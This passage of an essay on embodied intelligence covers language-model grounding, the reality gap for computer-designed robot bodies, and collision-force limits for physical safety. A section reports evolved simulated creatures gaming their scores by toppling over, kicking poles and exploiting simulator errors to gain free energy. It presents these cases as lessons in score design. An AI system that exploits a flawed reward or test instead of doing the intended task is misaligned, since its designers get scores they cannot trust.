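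Chalmers cites studies by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and colleagues that measured how much of this gets into text. A language model represents each colour word as a list of numbers, and similar colours have similar lists, so the list for orange is closer to the one for red than to the one for blue. Models trained only on text about colours arranged them in nearly the same way as models also trained on images. Chalmers reports that the same holds for actions, and that a text-only model needs only brief further training before its representations can help control a body.

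This reply leaves a weaker version of the thesis, in which someone must have had a body, but not necessarily the machine. Tests of language models cannot refute this version, because the models learned from text written by people with bodies. But it gives engineers no reason to build a body for each new system unless the system needs knowledge that people have never written down, which may include how hard to squeeze a wet plate.

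Another reply is that action in software is also interaction. Like the person with the barometer, a model that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again is changing something and observing a result it does not control. In Farsight, the roboticist Andrew Philippides similarly says that a machine can be situated, meaning that it is in an environment and aware of being in one, without a body being important. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) suggests building models that perceive and act in virtual worlds.

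It is hard to reject this reply and still count the unimals as evidence for embodiment, since they too exist only in software. Their simulation includes friction and gravity, which a puzzle game lacks. That is a good reason to expect unimals to learn more about walking, but it does not show that they would learn more about causes in general.

### Thought without senses

Chalmers also argues that a mind could, in principle, do without senses. He asks readers to imagine a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any senses and has no mental images. It might judge that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being is conceivable, at least at first sight. Chalmers holds that whatever is conceivable in this way is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, so he looks for such a reason in theories that tie thought to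 the senses, the body or the environment.

Chalmers distinguishes a weak form of each theory, in which some thoughts depend on the body, as the concept of red depends on seeing, from a strong form, in which all thoughts do. Only the strong form would rule out a pure thinker, and he considers the evidence for it poor, especially for abstract subjects such as mathematics.

Chalmers concedes that a pure thinker, one without senses, could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "walking", and perhaps not space. It also could not think about Barack Obama as a particular person if it had no link to the outside world. Receiving text would be enough, because the name would connect it to him through the people who use it. Chalmers argues that language models' lack of senses does not rule out their thinking, but he does not claim that they do think.

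Chalmers's argument about a pure thinker concerns what could exist, whereas Chen's claim is about how intelligence begins. Chalmers thinks a human born without any senses would very likely never develop the ability to think. Conceiving of a pure thinker does not explain how anyone could produce one, so the record of actual language models is stronger evidence against Chen's claim than this argument is.

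Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) offer a possible answer to Chalmers in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They argue that the important thing current models lack is the body as felt from inside, such as hunger, warmth and the effort to keep blood sugar steady. An animal must keep these states within narrow limits to survive, so they are more than another stream of input. In their view, people use this inner sense to understand others, even when someone at dinner asks where the salt is.

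As evidence, Kadambi and colleagues describe displays in which a few moving dots mark the positions of a person's limbs. People see a human figure at once, but one model described a slightly rotated display as a constellation. This is weak support for their view, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and Kadambi and colleagues themselves expect more training to fix such mistakes. Chalmers also accepts that a system without feelings would not fully understand "hunger". He and Kadambi and colleagues disagree about whether this gap weakens the system's thinking on other subjects. He points out that GPT-4 did about equally well on standardised exams with and without image training, but that comparison does not answer Kadambi and colleagues, because images are not bodily feelings.

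Their remedy may not require a physical body, since one of their suggestions is to give models simulated internal states to regulate.

### A body that does not count

Beaulieu, who was at Bongard's university, and Kriegman, who has often worked with Bongard, agree that keeping oneself going is what matters, but draw a more radical conclusion. They see no reason in principle why choosing movements should make a machine more intelligent than choosing words, since a robot and an image classifier both turn inputs into outputs that engineers selected in advance.

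In their account, a living thing is embodied because it constantly builds, repairs and alters the body it depends on, and can acquire senses that nobody planned. A phone can warn that its battery is low, but running flat does not harm it, and it works again once somebody plugs it in. They call machines that copy the form of life without this self-maintenance "glamour muscles". By their standard, a program that cannot move could be more embodied than a walking, talking robot.

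Bongard said in 2023 that "slapping a body onto a brain" does not produce embodied intelligence. If he is right, the humanoid tests are not evidence about embodiment, whether the models pass or fail. But by the same standard, the unimals and most of the other robots in this literature don't count as embodied intelligence either, because people chose all their tasks, sensors and materials.

Beaulieu and Kriegman require a machine to maintain and redesign itself. The closest their essay comes to an example is a device by the cyberneticist Gordon Pask. He grew metal threads in a chemical solution and supplied energy for further growth only where the threads' output showed a response to sound. The threads developed into a vibration sensor that he had not designed. Pask still decided which response to reward, though, and the device did one simple thing. Nobody has yet built a machine that meets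 Beaulieu and Kriegman's requirement, so we can't compare its intelligence with that of a language model.

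## From simulated creatures to physical machines

Most computer-designed bodies exist only in software. In *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots*, Strgar, Matthews and colleagues (2024) list 48 earlier design experiments, starting with Sims's, only about a quarter of which led to a physical machine. They add that nobody had built a robot from the searches that train a new controller for every body, such as Evolution Gym and the unimal experiment. A design from such a search might score well in simulation but barely move as a physical robot.

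### What a simulator leaves out

Part of the reality gap comes from how simulators model contact with the ground. They usually reduce the grip between foot and floor to one or two numbers, but on a real floor grip varies with dust and wear. A four-legged robot that pushes off hard in simulation may only scrape its feet along the floor once it is built.

Motors also respond late. If a robot swings its legs twice a second and each motor takes 50 milliseconds to deliver the commanded force, every push arrives a tenth of a stride late, perhaps after the foot has left the ground. A simulator can give the controller the body's exact tilt, but a real tilt sensor gives noisy readings, so the controller may correct for a stumble that never happened.

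Materials, especially soft ones, vary and wear out. *Learning Soft Millirobot Multimodal Locomotion with Sim‐to‐Real Transfer* compares three tiny magnetic robots made by the same procedure. They differed because of chance variation in fabrication, bending during handling and gradual decay of the material, so the same motor commands could suit one robot but not another. An automatic search on the real robots still found a way for each to move forward within a limited number of trials, and it did better when it started from simulated results.

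Some simulated parts are impossible to make. In *Efficient automatic design of robots*, Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023) designed a soft robot whose simulated muscles could extend past the edge of its body. The real muscles were hollow bladders inside silicone and needed a wall around them, so the team filled everything within 3 millimetres of the edge with passive material.

A search makes all these errors worse because it keeps the designs with the highest simulated scores. Suppose a hundred designs would each travel 20 centimetres when built, and the simulated distance for each is wrong by up to 10 centimetres in either direction. The winner will probably have a simulated distance of nearly 30 centimetres, because its error happens to be in its favour.

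### Falling over instead of walking

Sometimes the simulator is accurate but the score is flawed. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) collected 32 stories from researchers whose evolutionary searches surprised them. They chose these from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the stories show that such surprises can happen but not how often.

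When Sims first tried to evolve walking, he hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movements, and he scored creatures by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. The process produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some somersaulted, which carried them further. When a uniform pole four metres tall topples without slipping, its centre moves two metres horizontally, giving an average speed of 0.2 metres per second over the test. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much, also without a controller. Sims therefore began later tests only after each creature had settled.

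Peter Krcah had this problem twice when he tried to produce creatures that jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but a few produced a tall tower that stood still. He then scored them by the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, since a motionless tower cannot raise its lowest block.

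This time some creatures consisted of a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times better than before, and Krcah discovered the trick only when he watched them move. Lehman and colleagues do not describe a third version of the score, but one could measure the lowest point of the whole body at every moment, because some part of a toppling pole is always near the ground.

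Building these creatures would not have exposed the mistake, because a real tower would also fall over and cover roughly the distance the simulator predicted.

### Free energy from bad physics

Other creatures depended on errors in the simulator. Sims scored swimmers by speed and wanted them to push against the water, but some reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts.

The cause was the simple way in which his program calculated motion. It assumed that forces and speeds stay constant during each time step, which is nearly true for slow movements and badly wrong for fast ones. For a weight bouncing on a spring, this method multiplies the energy at every step by

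1 + (2πf·Δt)²

where f is the number of bounces per second and Δt is the length of the step. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 0.4 per cent per step. One that bounces ten times a second gains about 39 per cent per step, so fast twitching becomes a source of energy. Sims had to patch the simulator.

Sims wanted his jumping creatures to push off the ground, but an error in the collision program threw them into the air if they knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way. He patched this error too.

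Cheney and his colleagues wanted their soft robots to travel by using their muscles, but some evolved to exploit a feature of the simulator instead. To save computing time, the program used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, on the assumption that smaller bodies were more stable. Some robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the steps so long that the bottom cells sank into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed them out with an upward force, and the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor. To stop this, the team raised the minimum body size, changed the calculation of the time step and added damping where cells touched the ground.

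Unlike the toppling towers, these robots would fail as soon as somebody built them, since a real floor does not supply free energy.

### Why a free body adds loopholes

Let R(m, c) again be the score of a robot with morphology m and controller c, and let V(m, c) be how well the robot does what its designer wants. The designer picks R because it agrees with V for the robots that come to mind. For an ordinary four-legged body, distance travelled in ten seconds is a reasonable measure of how well the robot walks. If the search can also change m, it can reach bodies the designer never considered, for which R may be high and V close to zero. The best score in this larger set is at least as high as before, but the robot that achieves it may be less useful.

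A body can affect the score in ways that a controller cannot:

- It sets the starting conditions. A tall creature begins with energy stored in its height.
- It determines what a measurement refers to. The "lowest block" is a foot on one creature and the end of a pole on another.
- It can change how the simulator works, as Cheney's robots did by having few cells.

In a milder example, the unimal experiment used head height to detect falls, but the shortest bodies could lie on the floor without being detected.

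A search can still exploit loopholes when the body is fixed. In an experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that the arm would have to push a box around a table. The search changed only the controller, but it found ways to hit the box that forced the fingers open and made them grip it. Fixing the body also rules out useful designs that people might not expect, such as the flat-backed climber that none of Evolution Gym's human designers thought of.

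### Three ways to narrow the gap

One remedy is domain randomisation, which randomly varies the simulator so that a design has to work under many conditions. If θ stands for uncertain settings such as friction, motor delay and sensor noise, the search maximises the average score R(m, c, θ) over many values of θ instead of the score for one value.

Suppose one robot travels 10 metres when friction is 0.5, but only 2 metres when it is 0.3 or 0.7. Another travels 7 metres in all three cases. A simulator with friction fixed at 0.5 ranks the first robot higher, but averaging over the three values favours the second, by 7 metres to 4.7. Averaging over varied conditions sacrifices some peak performance and protects only against differences that the designers thought to include. It also doesn't fix a badly chosen score, since a tower that scores well by falling over can do so at any of these friction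 values.

Manufacturing limits rule out parts that nobody can make. Engineers can discard unbuildable designs after the search or include the limits in the search. Matthews and colleagues compared these approaches for the muscles near the edge of their robot. When they repeated the search from the same starting body with the limit included, they got nearly the same design. Adjusting the design afterwards did little harm in this case, but a limit that removed a whole leg would presumably matter more.

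The third remedy is to correct the simulator from measurements. *The science of soft robot design* describes how engineers build a first version of the robot, record its behaviour in a few experiments and adjust the simulation to match. They then optimise the body and the controller in the corrected simulation. The correction is most reliable for bodies similar to the one measured, but the search is meant to find different ones, so the engineers may have to build and measure again.

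Robot bodies can also be evolved without a simulator. In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015) used a "mother robot" that designed and assembled small moving machines. An automatic set-up tested each machine in the real world, and the results guided the next designs. This avoids the reality gap, but physical trials are slow. Strgar and colleagues count 100 designs in a run of this experiment, compared with 4,000 in a run of the unimal experiment.

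### Three printed robots

*Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (Lipson and Pollack, 2000) described the first robots whose bodies were designed by evolutionary search and then manufactured automatically. The robots were made of bars connected by ball-and-socket joints, and a small neural network drove motors that lengthened and shortened some of the bars. The robots had no sensors, so they repeated a pattern of movement whatever happened around them.

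Each search began with 200 designs that had no bars or neurons, and ran for 300 to 600 generations. A design's score was the distance that the robot's centre of mass moved during 12 cycles of its network. To guard against the reality gap, Lipson and Pollack simulated only slow movements in which the robot would be stable at every moment, gave the bars the properties of the plastic they planned to use, and added noise. A program turned the winning designs into solid shapes, and a 3D printer made each body in one piece in 12 to 22 hours. The only manual work was snapping in the motors.

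The table compares three robots with their simulated versions. Lipson and Pollack adjusted the physical distances because the printed robots were smaller.

| Robot | Simulated distance (cm) | Measured distance (cm) | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 | 100% |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 | 38% |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 | 27% |

All three robots moved in the way the simulation had predicted, which Lipson and Pollack describe as faithful reproduction, but the distances matched less well. In simulation the pusher went more than twice as far as the tetrahedron, but on a real surface the tetrahedron went furthest, so an engineer who trusted the simulated scores would have chosen the wrong robot. Lipson and Pollack blame limbs that slipped on the surface, which means their friction model was unrealistic. The shortfall was largest for the robot with the highest simulated score,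 as one would expect if the search favours designs that benefit from errors in the simulation, though three robots are too few to establish a pattern.

### Machines made from frog cells

In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) built machines from living tissue. These machines, known as xenobots, are a little under a millimetre long and consist of skin and heart muscle cells from the frog *Xenopus laevis*. The heart cells contract by themselves, and the shape of the body turns the contractions into movement. Xenobots have no nervous system, so the computer designed only their shape and the placement of muscle.

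The first xenobot designs did not transfer from simulation to reality. The team had simulated them on land and let evolution tune the timing of every muscle cell, which produced powerful bounding gaits. The simulated bodies were completely off the ground for an average of 47 per cent of the gait cycle, whereas real xenobots are slightly heavier than water and always rest on the bottom of their dish.

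Kriegman and colleagues then used all three remedies. They added buoyancy and drag to the simulator, and gave the muscle cells random timing so that a design could not depend on exact coordination. They also rejected designs that were more than half muscle and designs they could not build. Living tissue closes small gaps, so designs could not rely on narrow notches; preliminary tests had shown that only those at least 100 micrometres wide would last. With the corrected simulator and random timing, designs touched the ground for 93.3 per cent of the time, up from 52.7 per cent.

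To build a xenobot, the team let frog stem cells clump together, added a layer of heart tissue and carved the result by hand with forceps and a hot wire. They made six copies of one design and recorded 27 ten-minute runs. The direction of movement matched the simulation (p < 0.01). The xenobots travelled significantly less far when turned upside down, as did the simulated design. Drifting water would have carried them equally far either way up, so their shape mattered.

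This is good evidence for one design, but mostly about its direction of movement, since the paper's main text does not compare simulated and measured speeds. The team also made the real world more like the simulator by suppressing the tiny beating hairs that would otherwise have moved the xenobots. The real heart cells coordinated their contractions, which helped, whereas the simulator had treated the timing as random. The team showed another evolved behaviour, carrying an object in a pouch, only in simulation. They built a body with the necessary hole but gave it no muscle.

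### Ten attempts and ten million

Matthews and colleagues designed their soft robot with gradients instead of evolution. The program started with a random two-dimensional block containing 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle. After each simulated run, it calculated how moving or resizing the holes and patches would change the robot's speed. Nine revisions took less than 30 seconds on a laptop and raised the speed from almost zero to 0.5 body lengths per second. In 100 repetitions from different starting blocks, the average final speed was 0.45 body lengths per second, and the robots consistently developed legs.

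The team cast the first optimised design in silicone at a quarter of its simulated size and pumped air into its muscles through a tube. This robot moved significantly further than a physical copy of the random starting design (p < 0.01, with six runs against five). This shows that the improvement carried over to the physical robot, but the text does not give a measured speed to compare with the simulated speed of 0.5.

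The two speeds are hard to compare because the simulated muscles pulsed about six times a second and the real ones twice. If each pulse moved the real robot as far, relative to its size, as it moved the simulated one, the real robot would travel at about 0.17 body lengths per second. The team also dusted the robot and floor with cornstarch to match the simulator's friction, and usually placed the robot between rails to keep it straight. A robot used outside the laboratory would have to move on surfaces whose friction had not been adjusted for it.

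Strgar and colleagues returned to evolution and combined it with gradient-based training of the controllers. Each run evolved a population of 10,000 bodies for 1,000 generations, or about 10 million designs. A filter then selected those that were easiest to manufacture. They built one of these from 3D-printed hexagons and springs made of an alloy that changes shape when heated, and report that it kept its optimised behaviour. Simulated bodies could have hundreds of independently controlled springs, whereas the built robot had four, so the result is little evidence of whether the most complex designs would work as physical robots.

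These machines test whether a body designed in simulation moves the same way once built. They mostly do not test whether a body that learns quickly in simulation, as Gupta and colleagues measured in unimals, also learns quickly when built. The printed robots had no sensors, and the silicone robot's muscles all pulsed together, so neither kind could learn from what it sensed. Newer algorithms have not necessarily been tested for this either, since Dai and colleagues tested their 2026 method only in simulation.

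Manufacturing and control have also developed somewhat separately. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe a tradition of computational robot design that deals with materials, electronics and fabrication but often simplifies the controller. Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that they improved only speed, and only in one behaviour. They wrote that optimising a robot for reliability, safety and energy efficiency across several behaviours was still an unsolved problem.

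## How body design affects physical safety

A machine with a body can hurt people in ways that software alone cannot. *Robots and AI are not one moral category* (Küçükuncular, 2026) contrasts a recommender system, whose failures often concern information or access, with a robot, whose failures can injure someone immediately even if its program is simple. Good body design can reduce this danger, and for a simple collision an engineer can calculate by how much.

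### The force of a collision

Suppose a robot arm hits a person's chest. A simple model treats the moving arm as a mass m_R, the part of the person that recoils as a mass m_H, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness k. The person is standing still and the arm arrives at speed v. The spring shortens until both masses move at the same speed, when the force is greatest. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) derive the force in three steps in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*.

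Momentum does not change, so the shared speed at greatest compression is m_R·v/(m_R + m_H). The two masses moving at that speed have less kinetic energy than the arm had before the impact. The difference is

½μv², where μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H)

The spring now holds this energy. A spring that pushes with force F stores F²/2k, and setting the two amounts equal gives

F = v√(μk)

If a 10 kg arm moving at 0.5 metres per second hits a 40 kg person whose chest has a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, the reduced mass μ is 8 kg. Of the arm's 1.25 joules of kinetic energy, 1 joule goes into compressing the chest and 0.25 joules remain as movement. The force peaks at about 224 N, roughly the weight of a 23 kg suitcase, 28 milliseconds after first contact, when the chest is compressed by 9 millimetres.

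Speed matters most in this formula. Halving the speed halves the force, whereas halving the stiffness reduces the force by only 29 per cent. But stiffness is easy to change by a large factor. If the arm has a soft cover with a stiffness of 5 N/mm, the cover and the chest act as two springs in series, with a combined stiffness of 1/(1/25 + 1/5), or about 4.2 N/mm, and the peak force falls to about 91 N.

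The cover has to be thick enough to shorten by 18 millimetres, which is how far it has compressed at 91 N. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, extend the formula to covers that reach their limit of compression. If a cover of stiffness k_s can shorten by at most d, it absorbs ½k_s·d² and the chest absorbs the rest. In the example, a cover that can shorten by only 10 millimetres absorbs a quarter of a joule and the peak force is about 194 N, so most of the cover's benefit is lost.

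A springy joint instead separates the motor from the arm it drives. Suppose 6 of the 10 kg come from the motor and gears, and the joint is so soft that they add little to the impact. The remaining 4 kg still hit the chest at full speed, with a peak force of about 151 N. In this example the cover helps more than the joint, though engineers can combine them.

### What the standards allow

To decide whether 91 or 224 N is acceptable, engineers use ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that sets limits for each part of the body. According to Zanella and colleagues, the limits draw partly on a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until they felt pain. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh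 and Najafi, 2023) reproduces a table of the limits, which gives 65 N for the face, 140 N for the chest and 220 N for the thigh. The chest's mass and stiffness in the example also come from that paper.

These limits apply to sustained contact. For contact shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice as much force, so the limit for the chest rises to 280 N. The padded arm passes in both cases, but the bare arm, at 224 N, passes only if it bounces off instead of continuing to press that hard.

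Being trapped changes the result by far more than this doubling. The specification gives a hand a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm. If the same 10 kg arm hits a free hand at 0.5 metres per second, the hand is knocked aside and the peak force is about 103 N. If the hand is lying on a table, it cannot recoil, so μ becomes the full 10 kg and the force is about 433 N. Zanella and colleagues note that the specification's speed formula does not treat the trapped case separately, and they recommend treating the person as infinitely heavy wherever the robot could pin someone.

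In 2025 the main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, incorporated most of this material. The introduction to its second part (ISO, 2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application, including the tool and the task, can be collaborative. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that installers now have to measure contact forces and pressures. The new edition also names rounded edges, larger contact areas and soft surfaces as body design measures that reduce risk. The force limits are in an informative annex, which offers guidance but is not binding.

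The standard covers workplaces where only working adults are present. Its first part (ISO, 2025) excludes consumer products, healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public. The standard therefore does not cover a child at home, and nobody measured the pain limits on children.

The existing industrial standards also do not address the hazards of robots that have to balance, according to BSI, the British standards body. A standard for these robots, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in mid-2026, according to ISO. An emergency stop makes a fixed arm safer but can make a two-legged robot fall over. If a humanoid 1.3 metres tall topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at about 6 metres per second, twelve times the speed of the arm in the example. Gupta and colleagues measured passive stability in unimals because it might help learning. It would also make robots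 safer to switch off, because they would stay upright without power to their motors.

### Crash tests and padded arms

In *Requirements for Safe Robots* (2009), Sami Haddadin and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center used car-industry equipment to measure robot collisions. They drove a lightweight arm into a crash-test dummy and then evaluated several heavier industrial robots. They used the Head Injury Criterion, which estimates the risk of serious head injury from how sharply the head accelerates. When the head was free to move, the values stayed low at speeds of up to 2 metres per second, and above a certain robot mass, additional mass made little difference.

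The collision formula shows why, beyond a certain point, extra robot mass adds little to the peak force when the head is free to move. With the specification's values of 4.4 kg for the head and 150 N/mm for the skull's stiffness, a 10 kg arm moving at 0.5 metres per second produces a peak force of about 338 N. An infinitely heavy arm produces about 406 N, only a fifth more, because the light head moves away. Both forces far exceed the specification's 130 N limit for the skull, which concerns pain rather than the serious injury covered by the Head Injury Criterion. If the head is against a wall, the force keeps growing with the robot's mass, and Haddadin and colleagues found that trapping could be a serious threat even with light robots.

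Svarny, Matej Hoffmann and colleagues tested padding in 2,250 collisions between three robot arms and a device that imitates the back of a hand. In some tests the device was fixed in place, like a trapped hand, and in others it could slide away. The padding, a commercial product called AIRSKIN, consists of airtight pads with pressure sensors inside. It can serve only as padding, or it can also trigger a stop when something presses on it.

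The table shows the results for one of the arms, a UR10e. Each value is the average change in peak force compared with the same arm without a cover.

| Cover | Hand trapped | Hand free to move |
|---|---|---|
| Padding only | −6% | −40% |
| Padding and a gentle stop | −10% | −39% |
| Padding and an emergency stop | −56% | Not tested |

When the hand could move, the padding alone reduced the force, and connecting the sensors made no difference. Forces were highest when the hand was trapped. In that case the padding helped very little and most of the reduction came from stopping the arm quickly, so safety depended on the controller. Padding can even interfere with the arm's own collision detection, because the force takes longer to reach the level the arm can detect.

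The emergency stop had a drawback too. It locked the joints, so the arm kept pressing against the device instead of bouncing off, though with a force below 140 N.

The measurements also show that the simple formula is rough. In some set-ups, the arm could move at up to four times the specified speed and stay within the force limits. But in some slow collisions, the UR10e delivered as much momentum as a 60 kg object would have, although its calculated mass was 12.5 kg. Svarny and colleagues conclude that engineers need to measure the forces where the robot will work.

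A controller can also make an arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, which raises the speed that the specification's formula permits. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi designed such a controller and tested it on two simulated arms. In a real collision the force can peak within about 30 milliseconds, so the benefit would depend on how quickly the sensors and motors respond, while the benefit of a lighter arm or a soft cover would not.

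### Springs, soft arms and knives

Elastic parts add their own hazard because a spring can store energy slowly and release it quickly. If a 50-watt motor winds a spring for half a second, the spring stores 25 joules, enough to drive a 2 kg arm to 5 metres per second if there are no losses. If the release takes a twentieth of a second, the motor alone could supply only 2.5 joules in that time, enough for 1.6 metres per second. At 5 metres per second, the 2 kg arm would hit the chest in the earlier example with a peak force of about 1,090 N, nearly five times that of the slow 10 kg arm.

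Engineers sometimes want the extra speed that an elastic joint can provide. In *Kick It with Elasticity* (2009), Haddadin and colleagues studied robots that play football and found that an elastic joint could move faster in a kick than its motor could drive it. The spring also protected the joint from the shock of the kick. However, the added speed can make the robot more dangerous to a person standing nearby.

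Soft arms are also harder to position. An arm with a stiffness of 1 N/mm at its tip sags by about 20 millimetres when it picks up a 2 kg bottle, compared with about 2 millimetres for an arm with 10 N/mm. A controller can correct for the sag if it knows the load and how the arm bends, but *Exploring Embodied Intelligence in Soft Robotics* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) notes that soft robots often have complex dynamics that are difficult to model and control. An arm that misses its target may bump into things that a more precise arm would avoid.

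This may be one reason why soft robots have not spread further. Cianchetti (2021), in *Embodied Intelligence in Soft Robotics Through Hardware Multifunctionality*, counts intrinsic safety among their theoretical advantages. He says that engineers have used these advantages well in a few areas, such as biomedical devices and grippers for delicate food, but that nobody had yet clearly demonstrated an application with a revolutionary impact.

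A soft arm also does little to reduce the danger from a sharp object in its hand. The padded arm's 91 N produces a pressure of about 0.9 N/mm² when spread over one square centimetre, but a hundred times that through a knife point of one square millimetre. Zanella and colleagues explain that the permitted force is the permitted pressure multiplied by the contact area, so a tool that halves the area also halves the permitted speed. Because a change of gripper can make a safe arm unsafe, the 2025 standard assesses the whole application.

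In *Soft-Tissue Injury in Robotics* (2010), Haddadin and colleagues tested this hazard by having a robot arm drive knives and other sharp tools into materials including animal tissue. Collision detection, which stopped the arm when it met unexpected resistance, could prevent or reduce the injury. The blade was equally sharp in every test, so the protection came from the controller.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in embodied AI, that robots should have both software that checks whether a planned action is physically safe and hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands while the robot is moving. Their reason is that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement. "Bring me the knife quickly" is an example.

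### Robots that keep going after damage

A machine can also injure people because part of it has failed. Researchers have mostly studied damage as a reliability problem, asking whether a damaged robot can keep working.

In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that works out the layout of its body. It makes a movement, records how its body tilts, and generates several models of itself that would explain the readings. It then chooses the next movement to be as informative as possible by finding one for which the models' predictions differ. Once it has a good model, the robot uses it to find a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a different gait.

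Antoine Cully and colleagues made recovery much faster by doing most of the computation in advance. In *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (2015), they used simulations of an undamaged six-legged robot to build a map of thousands of gaits and how well each worked. After being damaged, the robot tried a promising gait from the map, measured its speed, and revised its predictions for similar gaits up or down. In less than two minutes, it found a gait that worked, without diagnosing the damage.

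In both experiments, the new behaviour came from the controller, since the damaged body did not change, but the body helped by having redundant parts. A six-legged robot that loses a leg still has five to walk on, whereas a two-wheeled robot that loses a wheel cannot drive normally, however it is reprogrammed.

In *Automated Shapeshifting for Function Recovery in Damaged Robots* (2019), Sam Kriegman, Bongard and colleagues helped damaged simulated soft robots recover function by changing the body's shape instead of the controller. They cut parts off the robots, then used a computer search to find a new shape for the remaining body in which the old commands would work again.

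*Reconfigurable Legged Metamachines That Run on Autonomous Modular Legs* (2025), by Chen Yu, Kriegman and colleagues, provides the clearest example of a body contributing to physical safety. Their robots are made of single-jointed legs, each a complete machine that can move by itself. People can join the legs in many arrangements. If one breaks off, the others still have everything they need to move, so the robots can survive damage that would disable an ordinary legged robot. The controller still matters, because the remaining legs have to move in a way that suits the new arrangement.

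It is not always safe for a damaged robot to keep operating. A robot that tries unfamiliar movements to learn how it is damaged may be harmless on an empty floor but dangerous in a kitchen. A broken leg can have a sharp edge, and a limping robot may fall more often. None of these four studies tested recovery with people nearby.

The AIRSKIN cover instead stops the robot when a pad tears and can no longer protect anyone. The air inside each pad is at slightly higher pressure than the air outside, so a tear lets it escape, and sensors detect the drop in pressure. Stopping is usually better than finding a new way to work for a fixed arm in a factory, but it could be worse for a robot carrying someone downstairs. Feng and colleagues treat the ability to recover as a separate part of safety because physical actions are often irreversible.

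### Safety in co-design scores

The best-known searches over body designs reward speed, distance or progress on a task, but not physical safety. A unimal that fell, for example, lost the same reward however hard it landed. The two-joint arm studied by Zhang and colleagues had to avoid obstacles, which comes closer to safety, but avoiding contact is different from limiting the force when contact happens.

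*Fast and "Soft-Arm" Tactics* (2004), an older example by Antonio Bicchi and Giovanni Tonietti, does include injury. They looked for the fastest way to move an arm with adjustable joint stiffness from one position to another, while keeping head injury from a collision at any moment below a set limit. The solution was to keep the joints stiff while the arm moved slowly, near the start and end, and soft while it moved fast in the middle. This is a small case of co-design because stiffness, a property of the body, was chosen together with the movement, but the arm's shape, size and number of joints did not change.

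The same idea could enter a search over whole bodies. Let m once more stand for a robot's morphology and c for its controller, and let F(m, c) be the highest contact force in a set of simulated collisions. The search would then

maximise R(m, c), subject to F(m, c) ≤ F_limit

Suppose a bare arm earns a reward of 10 with a peak force of 224 N, and a padded one earns 9 with 91 N. With a limit of 140 N, the search rejects the bare arm. A designer might instead subtract a penalty, say 0.01 for every newton above the limit. The bare arm then scores 9.16 and still wins, because its higher reward outweighs the penalty for a force that could hurt someone. A strict limit avoids this, but early in a search, when most designs exceed it, it gives little guidance about which ones are closest to passing.

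Another method is to solve the collision formula for speed and give each body its own top speed, v = F_limit/√(μk). With a force limit of 140 N, the bare arm in the example may move at up to 0.31 metres per second and the padded one at up to 0.77, provided its cover can compress by 28 millimetres. If the task rewards speed, this method pushes the search towards lighter and softer bodies without a separate reward for either property.

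The choice of simulated collisions would matter as much as the force limit. If the simulations include only people who are free to step back, the search may produce bodies that are dangerous to someone against a wall. The simulations would also need to include falls and the tools the robot will hold. The score also has to include how well the robot does its task because, as Zanella and colleagues note, a switched-off robot satisfies any force limit. Because of the reality gap, engineers would still have to build the winning design and measure how hard it hits.

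## Whether a body at risk makes an agent behave safely

A padded arm limits how hard a robot can hit somebody, but the controller still decides where the arm goes. Bongard's claim about safety concerns that decision. In the 2023 article that Jordan News reprinted, he calls the body the foundation of "cautious action" and, as far as he can see, "the only path to safe AI". His remarks there and elsewhere contain three arguments, and each could be right even if the others are wrong:

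- An agent that can suffer damage learns to be careful.
- An agent that learns by trial and error in the physical world finds out what it cannot do.
- People can give a machine a weak body at first, and add limbs and tools only after it has behaved safely.

### An agent that can suffer damage

Bongard told Farsight that AI needs a sense of its own fragility, and that without a body it has no "skin in the game". Reinforcement learning can make this precise. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for taking a fast route and 8 for a slow one, and on the fast route it has a 20 per cent chance of crashing into a shelf. If crashes do nothing to the robot, it will learn to take the fast route. If a crash disables it for long enough to lose 20 points from later deliveries, the fast route is worth only 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6 points on average, and the robot will learn to take the slow one without anyone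 writing a rule about shelves.

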